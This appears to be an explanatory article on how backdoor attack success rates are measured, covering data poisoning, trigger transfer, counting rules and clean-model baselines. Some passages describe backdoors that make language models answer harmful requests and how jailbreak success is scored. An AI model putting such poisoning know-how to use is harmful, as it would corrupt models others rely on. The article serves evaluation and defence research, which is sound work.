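# Measuring the attack success rate of a universal backdoor trigger and its transfer across models and datasets

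## Backdoor triggers, and what it means for one to transfer

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model, usually through its training data. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which activates the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, language models and models that process program code. They judge an attack mainly by its attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of inputs carrying the trigger for which the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Papers often report rates above 90% and add that the trigger "transfers", meaning that it still works with another model or another dataset. Researchers use that word for several quite different experiments, and the results of one cannot be substituted for those of another.

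### How a classifier learns, and how the poison gets in

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and computes a probability for each class in a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The computation depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, a developer collects correctly labeled pictures and runs an algorithm that gradually changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. The developer then measures accuracy on test pictures that were not used in training.

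*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, considers a customer who has an outside firm train a model and accepts it if it reaches a set accuracy on the customer's own test images. None of those images contains the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass. In one set of experiments with handwritten digits, the backdoored models' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without a backdoor.

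A concrete case helps from here on. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (bird, dog, truck, deer and so on), with 5,000 training pictures in each. The trigger is a black-and-white patch, three pixels by three, in a corner of the picture. The attacker wants the model to classify anything with the patch as a bird, which makes "bird" the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, worked with this setup. The attacker picks some training pictures at random, stamps the patch on each and changes its label to "bird". Someone then trains a model on the whole collection in the usual way, and the algorithm minimises

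$$\sum_{i} L(f(x_i), y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j} L(f(T(x_j)), y_{\text{target}})$$

Here *f* is the model, *L* is the loss, and *T* is the operation that stamps the patch onto an image. The first sum is over the clean images and the second is over the patched ones.

This plants a backdoor because the patch is the only feature the altered pictures reliably share. For example, the model learns from thousands of untouched pictures to associate wheels and a cab with "truck", but a patched truck labelled "bird" contradicts that association. Tying the patch strongly to "bird" lowers the second sum and hardly changes the first, because untouched pictures have no patch. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit classifiers that seemed only to detect the trigger. They found no such filters in their street-sign models, but a few groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired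 only when the trigger was present.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey), explain that a low rate makes the backdoor harder to plant, while a high one can damage the model's ordinary performance. In the bird example, Turner and colleagues found that about 75 altered pictures out of 50,000 were enough, a rate of 0.15%. Elsewhere in the same paper, the percentages refer only to pictures of the target class, so they are ten times higher than the share of the whole training set. For example, "6%" means 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set.

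A backdoor attack must make the model give the target output when the trigger is present and preserve its performance on clean data. The definition in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) includes both requirements. Both are needed because a model that answers "bird" to every input would have a perfect ASR when "bird" is the target output, but it would be useless.

### Labels changed or labels left correct

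The attack just described is called a dirty-label attack because the attacker changes labels. Its weakness is that the altered examples look wrong to anyone who inspects them. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech". Turner and colleagues showed that finding such examples can take little effort. They trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 trustworthy pictures and used it to rank a training set with 100 poisoned pictures among 50,000. They then inspected the 300 pictures with the highest loss and found that about 20 were poisoned.

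In a clean-label attack every label stays correct, so the attacker can stamp the patch only on real birds. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this restriction on the attacker's capabilities the "label limit". Under this limit, an attack with an ordinary patch mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class, 1,250 pictures, only one of the ten classes went above 50% ASR. The model can still classify a patched bird from its beak and wings, so the patch adds nothing that would reduce the loss.

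Turner and colleagues recovered much of the effect by making the poisoned pictures harder to recognise, with changes small enough that a person would still accept the label. With 75 such pictures, the ASR exceeded 50% on half the classes. An ASR therefore means little unless the labelling regime is reported with it, because 75 pictures plant a strong backdoor if the attacker may relabel them, a partial one if the attacker may only modify them, and almost none if the attacker may only add the patch.

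Computing those modifications required a model, and the attacker had no access to the one under attack. Turner and colleagues therefore used an independently trained classifier. A model used this way is called the surrogate model, and the model on which the attack is tested is called the victim model. A transfer experiment varies how much the two differ.

### Backdoors and adversarial perturbations

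An adversarial perturbation is also a change to the input that makes a model err, but it exploits what the model has learned without the attacker tampering with its training. Gu and colleagues called such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". In the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test data, whereas a perturbation requires control over only the test data.

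An attacker can use almost any pattern as a backdoor trigger, because the model is trained to respond to it. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. An attacker must search for a pattern that works if the model has no backdoor.

The distinction is less clear in practice, since an attacker can also search for a good trigger and then plant it. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on medical image models in which the trigger includes faint noise optimised on the model itself. Such noise might push some images into the target class even in a model with no backdoor. The ASR alone cannot separate this effect from the backdoor's, so the same triggered inputs should also be run on a model that was never poisoned.

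### Three uses of "universal"

Used without qualification, "universal trigger" should mean one fixed pattern that works on any input. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in another *SoK*, call a trigger static if it stays the same from input to input and dynamic if it varies. But a static trigger may still work only on some inputs. *BadNets* includes an attack that turned stop signs into speed-limit signs and targeted no other sign, and its digit experiments included a separate attack for each of the 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. A high ASR on one class is therefore no evidence that the trigger works on another.

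*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses "universal" for a backdoor that lets the attacker choose any target class. The paper describes most backdoors as many-to-one, because they send any input to a single predetermined class. Its own backdoor is many-to-many and designed for classifiers with thousands of classes. Each target class has its own pattern, so "universal" describes the backdoor as a whole rather than any single trigger. In the bird example, the attacker would carry ten different patches and use the one for the class they wanted.

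Finally, an attacker might hope for one trigger that works on every model. An attack that controls many classes won't necessarily achieve this, as *IU* (2026) illustrates. Its attack is universal in the many-to-many sense, and its triggers were generated from a convolutional network, the older standard design for images. The triggers transferred well to other convolutional networks. The ASR was lower on a vision transformer, which has a different internal structure, at 75.4% with 0.62% of the data poisoned. Even the transformer had been trained on poisoned data. Some adversarial perturbations work across many inputs and several architectures without any tampering, but they are not backdoors.

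### What moves from the first setting to the second

The meaning of a transfer claim depends mainly on what the attacker carried over. There are four main possibilities, and the victim model's owner does something different in each.

| What is carried over | What the victim's owner does | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger alone | Runs a model trained without the attacker's data | A weakness that both models happen to share |
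| Poisoned training data | Trains a model on the data | The new training run learning the same association |
| A component, such as a learned prompt or plug-in module | Adds it to an existing model, with no further training | The component having the same effect in its new surroundings |
| A whole backdoored model | Adapts it to a new task or distils it into another model | The backdoor surviving the adaptation |

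If only the bird patch is transferred to a clean classifier, there is no backdoor to activate and only ordinary error remains, because the model never learned to associate the patch with "bird". *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of how to audit training labels, measured that error with models trained on entirely clean labels. Those models classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" and 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat". The second rate is higher because dogs and cats resemble each other. A trigger with a far higher success rate than this on a clean model is working as an adversarial perturbation.

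When an attacker poisons the training data, the victim's own training creates the backdoor. Schneider and colleagues assume a developer who trains from scratch on pictures collected from the web and an attacker who never touches the resulting model. The backdoor forms anew in every training run, and its success depends on the details of that run. When Turner and colleagues ran their clean-label attack with "frog" as the target class, routine data augmentation (random flips and small crops of the training pictures) made a trigger patch in one corner essentially useless. The surrogate and the victim can also differ in dataset as well as architecture. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) covers nine pairings of surrogate and victim datasets.

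A component can be moved between models without any retraining. Khan and colleagues examine a prompt, which is a short series of learned tokens placed before the class names while the rest of the model stays frozen. An attacker could publish one in a public repository for users to plug into their own medical models. When Khan and colleagues moved the prompt and the trigger unchanged from one model to another, the backdoor often still worked, but transfer was asymmetric and varied with the dataset. Successful transfer from model A to model B therefore does not show that the backdoor will transfer from B to A.

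*Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) reports an average ASR of 99.96% on five datasets that its prompt module was not trained on. The experiment varied the data but not the model, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a new model.

A user who downloads a whole backdoored model gets the backdoor intact, but may destroy some of it by retraining. Gu and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers of US traffic signs that misclassified more than 90% of the triggered signs in their tests. To simulate a user retraining such a model, they retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly. A model without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones. The backdoor therefore survived retraining but was much weaker, with the trigger lowering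 accuracy by about 13 points. The Swedish classes do not include "speed limit", the backdoor's original target, so predictions of that target could not be counted, and Gu and colleagues reported lost accuracy instead.

Distillation is even harder for a trigger to survive, because the new "student" model learns from the outputs of the old "teacher" and inherits none of its weights. In tests on language models, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that a trigger made of a single token (a word or part of a word) had only a low ASR in the student.

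The results differ because the association between patch and target class is stored in the weights, and each kind of transfer treats the weights differently. Poisoned data can create the association in one architecture after another, but the patch alone has no effect on a model trained on clean data. A downloaded model may lose the association after a few hours of fine-tuning, even though the original poisoned data would plant it again in any model trained on them. A perturbation that fools many clean models does not show whether a planted association would survive retraining.

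### Who needs the measurements

Auditors of shared models and data are the most obvious users of transfer measurements. The NIST taxonomy warns that organisations become more exposed to planted behaviour as they rely more on pre-trained models, whether used directly or fine-tuned. The test auditors need depends on what they are auditing. Someone vetting a scraped dataset has to train models on it, and a hospital that has downloaded a prompt has to try it in the model it will run. Neither can rely on an ASR published for a different kind of transfer.

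Researchers need realistic attacks to test their defences against, and many have not had them. A 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used the harder ImageNet-1K. Most tests used dirty labels and simple visible patches, much like the easiest form of the bird example. When Abad and colleagues tried selected defences on harder datasets and stealthier attacks, performance fell substantially.

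If a paper claims that a universal trigger transfers, its setup should make clear what was transferred, whether the victim's owner trained anything afterwards, and whether the trigger had to work on inputs from every class or only one. Without these details, reviewers cannot compare the reported attack success rate with those in other papers.

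## Counting attack success

The attack success rate is a fraction, and researchers fill in its top and bottom in different ways. Two teams can therefore run the same attack on the same model and publish different numbers. In the usual version, the evaluator takes the test inputs that do not belong to the target class, adds the trigger to each, and counts how many the model then assigns to the target class:

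$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq t \ \text{and}\ f(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq t\}}$$

Here *f* is the backdoored model, *T* adds the trigger, *t* is the target class, and *y* is the true label of the test input *x*. To test the patch that makes the model classify everything as a bird, the evaluator stamps it on every test picture except those of birds, then divides the number classified as "bird" by the number stamped. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) gives the same definition in words for text classifiers.

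### Which inputs belong in the denominator

The bird images are excluded because a working classifier already labels them as birds, with or without the patch. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) removes all target-class samples from the test set "to avoid errors". Other definitions don't specify whether to exclude these samples. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), on speech classifiers, defines the ASR as the percentage of poisoned test samples that the model "misclassifies as the target label". Under that wording, a target-class sample can't count as a success, but it might still be included in the denominator.

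Suppose a sentiment test has 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, and the trigger should make the model answer "positive". It works on 410 of the negative reviews, so the ASR is 82%. If the evaluator also puts the trigger on the positive reviews, and the model classifies 98% of them correctly, that adds 490 spurious hits. The rate becomes 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, although the attack is no better. In general,

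$$\text{reported rate} = (1-p)\cdot \text{ASR} + p\cdot r$$

where *p* is the target class's share of the test set and *r* is the rate at which triggered inputs from that class keep their label. With ten balanced classes *p* is only 0.1, and the same mistake lifts an ASR of about 89% to 90%. It matters most in two-class tasks such as sentiment, spam and toxicity detection. There, a trigger that does nothing at all would still score about half.

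Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran triggered inputs through four unpoisoned models in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoors in large language models. On sentiment classification, these models had attack success rates between 51% and 57%. The most likely explanation is that the test included inputs from the target class, though models that were guessing would score about the same. If half the inputs came from that class and were all classified correctly, excluding them lowers the lowest rate for any backdoored model on this task from 87.5% to 75%.

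Another choice is whether to count inputs that the model gets wrong even without the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* counts only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly before the trigger is added. In the sentiment example, suppose the model already called 50 of the negative reviews "positive" and still does so with the trigger. Without those 50, the ASR is 360 out of 450, or 80%.

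*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses a less common formula. It counts hits only among non-target inputs but divides by the size of the whole test set. It also compares two models on the same input and does not count a hit if the first model already predicted the target. With the untriggered run in place of the first model, the sentiment attack scores 360 out of 1,000.

| Counting rule | Hits / inputs | Rate |
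|---|---|---|
| Non-target inputs only | 410 / 500 | 82% |
| Target-class inputs included | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Non-target inputs that the model first got right | 360 / 450 | 80% |
| New hits on non-target inputs, divided by the whole test set | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |

Under the last rule even a perfect attack couldn't exceed 50% on this test, or 90% with ten balanced classes.

Excluding inputs the model misclassifies without the trigger is reasonable, but it makes the denominator depend on the model. A victim with 70% clean accuracy and a surrogate with 95% would then be scored on different inputs, which could explain part of any gap between their success rates. Scoring both models only on inputs they both classify correctly would avoid this problem.

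The evaluator must also decide how to count sentences where the trigger doesn't fit. The trigger in *BITE* is a set of ordinary words, and the attack adds each one only where it reads naturally, so a sentence may receive several or, in principle, none. Because Gupta and colleagues define the rate over all non-target test instances, a sentence with no trigger word added stays in the denominator. Dropping such sentences would raise the ASR and change its meaning from how often the attacker succeeds to how often the trigger works once inserted.

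### One source class, or all of them

The formula above applies to an all-to-one attack, also called a many-to-one attack with a single target. If the attack has only one source class, the denominator contains only inputs from that class. For example, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, made an object detector mistake a person holding an umbrella overhead for a stop sign. Their success rate covers only people under umbrellas.

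An all-to-all attack assigns each class its own wrong answer under a fixed rule, such as cat for birds and deer for cats. No class needs to be excluded from the count, because the target always differs from the true label. Under a strict count, the attack succeeds only when the model gives the wrong answer that the rule assigns. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* uses a looser count, in which any correct prediction that becomes incorrect is a success. If a trigger merely scrambled the picture, so that the model guessed at random among ten classes, it would score about 90% on the loose count and about 10% on the strict one.

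A many-to-many backdoor has a separate ASR for each target class. Schneider and colleagues take the mean of these rates over every class in the dataset:

$$\text{total ASR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \text{ASR}_t$$

where *K* is the number of classes. This gives a class with few test pictures the same weight as one with many. It also leaves plenty of room for failures, since a mean of 95% over 1,000 classes is compatible with 50 targets that never work.

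### What an average can hide

Suppose the bird patch is tested on 100 pictures from each of the nine other classes. It works on 99 pictures in each of eight classes but on only 18 of the trucks. That makes 810 hits out of 900, an ASR of 90%, even though the patch usually fails on trucks. Anyone who claims that a trigger is universal should therefore report the ASR for each source class, or at least the lowest one.

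When class sizes are uneven, the pooled attack success rate (ASR) can differ from the mean of the per-class rates. If a test set has 900 cats and 100 trucks, and the trigger works on 95% of the cats and 45% of the trucks, the pooled ASR is 90% while the mean of the two class rates is 70%. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know which one the paper used.

The ASR can vary as much across targets as across source classes. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* includes a task in which a neural network reads a handwritten digit and a fixed symbolic program multiplies it by a second number, also between 0 and 9. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, the ASR was 99.9% when the target answer was 0, between 7% and 10% for the targets 1, 24 and 81, and zero for 13. The rates differ because the product is always 0 once the patch makes the network read "0", whereas no two digits multiply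 to 13. The mean over these five targets is about 25%, which is far from the rate for any of them. An attacker who can choose the target would choose 0, so the highest rate is the one to use when assessing the danger. The lowest rate matters for a claim that the attack can reach any class.

Averages over repeated training runs need the same care, because the mean can be far from the result of any single run. When an ordinary neural classifier replaced the symbolic program, the patch reached a mean ASR of 59.9% for the target 13, with a standard deviation of 48.9 points over five runs. That is almost the largest standard deviation possible for rates between 0 and 100% with this mean, so each run must have been close to 0 or 100%. Most likely, the attack succeeded almost every time in three runs and failed completely in two.

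A mean can also obscure a high false-alarm rate in one video. Zhao and colleagues measured how often their backdoor fired in video frames that did not meet the trigger condition. For one detector, the rates in three videos were 0.78%, 0% and 10.99%, which average 3.92%. Weighting the videos by their number of frames would give about 3.1%. In the worst video, many of the false alarms came from umbrellas held almost in the triggering position, where accidental activation is most likely.

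### When there is no label to match

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs the target label. Text generators, object detectors and image generators have no such simple test, so the evaluator has to write a rule for what counts as success. Li and colleagues put several kinds of backdoor into language models and measured each one's success separately. The rates below are for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, with the trigger present. The attack is a version of BadNets that uses a single trigger word.

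| What the attacker wants | Backdoored model | Never-poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen sentiment label | 100.00% | 53.66% |
| Text with a chosen sentiment towards a topic | 65.00% | 1.51% |
| A fixed refusal message | 94.50% | 0.21% |
| An answer to a harmful request | 87.88% | 26.32% |

The last column shows how often each rule counts a "success" when there is no backdoor. A model almost never produces the fixed refusal message by accident, so 94.5% is close to the backdoor's own effect. But some models answer harmful requests even without a backdoor. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 83.21% without poisoning and 89.80% with the BadNets backdoor, so the raw rate is not very informative until the evaluator subtracts the clean model's rate.

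The simplest way to score text output is to check it for a preset string. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, describe a hit as output that matches the preset answer exactly or contains it. Requiring an exact match misses an answer that differs by one harmless word, but accepting any output that contains the string also counts a reply that quotes it in order to reject it.

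For harmful requests, many studies look for signs of refusal instead. *AdvBench*, a widely used list of such requests, has no single correct harmful answer to match against. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) and *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which both test defences, count a reply as a successful attack if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this as its primary measure:

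$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{I}\,[\text{no phrase in } S \text{ occurs in } R(q)]$$

where *Q* is the set of test requests, *R(q)* is the model's reply, *S* is the list of phrases, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule is cheap and repeatable, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Gibberish, a change of subject or a refusal in unlisted words all count as successes. A harmful answer that opens with "Sorry" counts as a failure, because that word is on the *Backdoor Collapse* list.

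Keyword matching can greatly overcount successful attacks. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025) reported a 96.4% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 when it counted by keywords, but 69.2% for the same attacks when a second language model judged whether the replies were harmful. The study tested jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) rather than backdoors, but the counting problem is the same. A backdoor attack with a reported success rate of 96% on keywords alone may produce harmful content only about two-thirds of the time.

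Judge models allow a more precise rule. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), the judge counts a reply as a failure if it refuses, goes off task, or promises to help without giving anything substantive. It counts a detailed harmful answer as a success even if a short disclaimer comes first. Both criteria correct errors that a keyword list would make.

But the judge also makes errors. A judge that wrongly counts a tenth of all failed attacks as successes would produce an ASR of 10% for a backdoor that never fires. The ASR also depends on how strict the judge is, so results from two papers aren't directly comparable if they use different judges or give the same judge different instructions. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests ways of detecting poisoned language models, keeps each judge fixed and applies it identically to outputs with and without the trigger. This helps reveal a judge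 that is generally too lenient, because it will wrongly pass untriggered outputs too, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias.

For backdoors that turn a model against a named person or organisation, *ToxScreen* counts negative statements only among outputs that discuss the target. This excludes negative statements about other subjects, but it also shrinks the denominator. If 10 outputs in 100 mention the target and 9 of those are negative, the conditional rate is 90%, but the attack succeeded in only 9% of all outputs. A paper that uses this measure should therefore also report how many outputs mentioned the target.

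Object detectors draw boxes around the things they find and label each box, so an attacker may want a wrong label or no box at all. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of triggering video frames in which the detector misclassified the person and the share in which it missed the person. A missed detection may not be due to the attack, because detectors also miss people who are far away or badly lit, and some of these videos had people up to 17 metres from the camera. At 60 frames a second, consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so a test with thousands of frames contains far fewer independent trials, and a confidence interval based on the frame count would be too narrow.

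*AnywhereDoor* (2025) counts boxes instead of frames. It divides the number of boxes the attack successfully manipulated across all images by the number it targeted, and it defines success differently for each of the attacker's goals. An image with twenty targeted objects therefore counts as much as twenty images with one each. The box-based and frame-based success rates can differ for the same detector if the attack works better in sparse scenes than in crowded ones.

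For image generators, the evaluator can compute a similarity score between the output and the attacker's target image, and count the attack as successful if the score exceeds a threshold. The measured success rate then depends largely on the threshold. If most triggered outputs score 0.85, the attack looks nearly perfect at a threshold of 0.8 and looks like a failure at 0.9. Reporting the scores would give readers more information than reporting the percentage above a single threshold.

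### One quantity, several names

Researchers who work on text often call the ASR the label flip rate (LFR). Cheng and colleagues explicitly define the LFR over poisoned samples that did not originally belong to the target class. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) treats ASR and LFR as equivalent, but its formula divides by the whole "poisoned test dataset" without excluding the target class. The two definitions agree only if that dataset contains no samples originally from the target class.

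In speech research, "ASR" usually means automatic speech recognition. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), in which a particular person's voice activates the backdoor, therefore uses "backdoor success rate" (BSR) instead. It reports a separate rate for each target voice, including 49.9%, 53.2% and 67.7%. A search for "attack success rate" could easily miss these results.

Clean accuracy is abbreviated as CA, CACC or ACC, and each label can refer to different measurements. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested a backdoor that makes a language model comply with harmful requests. Their "clean accuracy" is the share of such requests that the model refuses when the trigger is absent. The 84.2% they report for a LLaMA-2 model implies that it complied with roughly 16% of harmful requests without the trigger. This metric does not measure whether the model can still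 perform ordinary tasks, such as summarising a document or answering a history question.

The abbreviation "BA" is the easiest to misread. In some papers it means backdoor accuracy, which is the attack success rate, and in others benign accuracy, which is accuracy on clean inputs. A BA of 95% could mean that the trigger nearly always works or that the model still performs well without it. Makhlouf and colleagues use "BA" for the backdoor attack itself. The formula behind a "BA" column therefore needs to be checked before the column is copied into a comparison table.

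## Checking that the backdoor caused the success

A correctly calculated ASR doesn't show why the triggered inputs received the target output. The trigger may have activated a planted behaviour, but it may also have spoiled the input, changed its actual meaning, or exploited a weakness the model would have had without poisoning. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs to run the same inputs on a clean model, try altered triggers on the backdoored model, and repeat the experiment with newly trained models.

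### The same inputs on a clean model

The first control is a clean model, trained in the same way as the backdoored one but on data without poison. The evaluator runs the same triggered inputs through both models. The rate at which the clean model gives the target output is the clean-model baseline, and the evaluator attributes only the excess over this baseline to the backdoor. If a clean classifier calls 4% of patched pictures "bird" and the backdoored one calls 95% of them "bird", the excess is 91 percentage points. A model downloaded from the internet is a weaker control because it may differ from the backdoored model in architecture or training, and the evaluator usually can't confirm that its training data were clean.

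In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran this control on two attacks against text classifiers whose trigger is a property of the whole text, which makes it hard to spot. One attack uses a program to rewrite each input in the style of poetry, Shakespeare, the Bible or song lyrics, and the other rephrases each input to fit a fixed sentence structure. For comparison, they tested an ordinary attack that inserts a trigger word. They trained one model on clean data and one on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered test set. The results below are for BERT, a widely used language model. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and OLID contains offensive and inoffensive posts.

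| Trigger and dataset | Poisoned BERT | Clean BERT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style, hate speech | 90.04% | 88.55% | 1.49 |
| Poetry style, SST-2 | 93.35% | 79.45% | 13.90 |
| Sentence structure, SST-2 | 98.18% | 25.46% | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure, OLID | 99.19% | 3.76% | 95.43 |
| Inserted word, SST-2 | 100% | 8.92% | 91.08 |

All five attacks score above 90% on the poisoned model, but poisoning contributes almost nothing to the poetry attack's success on hate speech. Across all four styles and three classifiers on that dataset, poisoning added between 0.18 and 4.57 percentage points. The baseline has to be measured separately for each dataset and model. On SST-2, the sentence-structure trigger had a baseline of 25.46% with BERT but 47.59% with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network.

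Shen and colleagues give two explanations for the high baselines. First, rewriting can produce text unlike the training data, which a classifier may get wrong even without a backdoor. They looked for such "out-of-distribution" text by measuring how improbable each sentence was under a language model, and flagged 21.1% of the poetry-style test set for SST-2. Out-of-distribution text can't be the whole explanation, since clean BERT gave the target label to 79.45% of the set.

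Second, rewriting a sentence can change its true label. The team used an automatic method to find sentences that might now deserve the target label, then read them. One was "this is the great work of polanski", which is positive, so a model that answers "positive" is correct and the original label no longer applies. An evaluator can check for this by asking people to label a sample of the triggered texts without showing them the originals.

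The team's proposed measure is the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

$$\text{ASRD} = \left|\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\,\right|$$

Here *f*ₚ is the model trained on partly poisoned data, *f*꜀ is the clean model, and *T*ₚ is the triggered test set used for both. This measure clearly improves on the raw ASR, but it has two weaknesses.

ASRD is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor raised or lowered the success rate. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) reports clean-model baselines for image models that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of unlabelled pictures. The attacker adds triggers to some of those pictures, and someone later trains a classifier on top of the model. With one coloured pattern as the trigger, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.89% for the backdoored model and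 57.04% for the clean model, a gain of 41.85 points. With another pattern, the rates were 0% and 57.61%. The second attack failed completely, yet its ASRD of 57.61 points is higher than that of the first. A signed difference avoids this problem because the second attack would score −57.61 points.

The difference is also limited by the clean model's rate, because a backdoor can't add successes where the clean model already gives the target label. For Bible-style sentences on SST-2, a clean ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) gave the target label 80.03% of the time, so poisoning could add at most 19.97 points. The poisoned version scored 97.79%, a gain of 17.76 points, or 89% of the possible gain. The poetry trigger on hate speech achieved only 13% of its possible gain. Shen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the success of these stealthy attacks is mostly "irrelevant to triggers". That fits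 the hate-speech result, but the ALBERT result could equally come from a strong backdoor, since the high clean rate made a much larger gain impossible. Reporting both rates as well as the difference lets readers distinguish these cases.

An attack with a high baseline can still do harm. Turning hateful posts into verse is a serious attack if it gets 88.55% of them past an unpoisoned filter and the verse is still hateful. But it works without tampering with the training data, and Shen, Jiang and colleagues argue that such attacks should be compared with other adversarial attacks.

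The ASR needs a baseline even when the trigger has no effect of its own, because models still confuse similar classes, as described earlier. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, which studies an attack that changes only training labels, calls this baseline the "clean-label floor", a term unrelated to clean-label attacks. The floor was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats. If a defence lowers the ASR to 6% on both pairs, it has removed the attack's effect on dogs and cats, but the rate for trucks and deer is still 60 times the floor.

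### Triggers that nobody planted

Some clean models respond to a fixed pattern almost as reliably as backdoored ones do. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these patterns natural backdoors, although the term "backdoor" usually refers to behaviour that someone planted. A fixed transformation counts as a natural backdoor if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the transformation sends most inputs of the attacked class or classes to a chosen target, and a person would still give the transformed inputs their original labels. The last condition excludes rewriting that changes a sentence's true label.

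The team searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Some had success rates that would be good for a planted backdoor. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. The planted patch they show for comparison covered 4.6%. In a sentiment classifier, the single word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test reviews.

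Tao, Wang and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, with some influence from architecture and training method. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, give the example of a face-recognition dataset in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses. The model may learn to recognise the glasses, and could then identify anyone else who wears them as that person. This association is much like the one between the patch and "bird", although nobody has tampered with the data.

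A deliberate search produced the patterns above. A black-and-white patch chosen without looking at a model is unlikely to be a natural backdoor, so its clean-model baseline will usually be low. A trigger optimised on a model is much more likely to exploit something already in the model. Tao, Shen and colleagues found a pattern of 822 changed pixels that made a clean ImageNet classifier label 70% of unseen loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. If an attacker had planted that pattern and reported a 95% success rate, the poison would have added only 25 percentage points.

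Because of natural backdoors, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't prove that a downloaded model was poisoned just by finding a small pattern that controls it. Scanners designed for planted backdoors detected at most 65 of the 315 natural ones, so a clean scan doesn't rule out natural backdoors. An auditor who has the training data can test the pattern on several models trained on a clean version of that data. If the pattern works on all of them, it probably comes from the ordinary data. It is better evidence of poisoning if it works only on the suspect model, though a single training run can also produce weaknesses of its own.

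### Wrong triggers and partial triggers

A low clean-model baseline shows that poisoning changed the model's behaviour, but not that the model responds only to the intended pattern. In the bird example, the backdoored model might call a picture "bird" whenever its corner contains any high-contrast patch. The evaluator can test this by shuffling the patch's black and white pixels or by moving the patch to another corner. If the shuffled patch works as well as the original, the model has learned a broader trigger than the attacker described.

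In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind on BERT with IMDB film reviews. The trigger was the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They then inserted shorter versions that an ordinary reviewer might write.

| Text added to the review | Clean model | Backdoored model |
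|---|---|---|
| The full trigger sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

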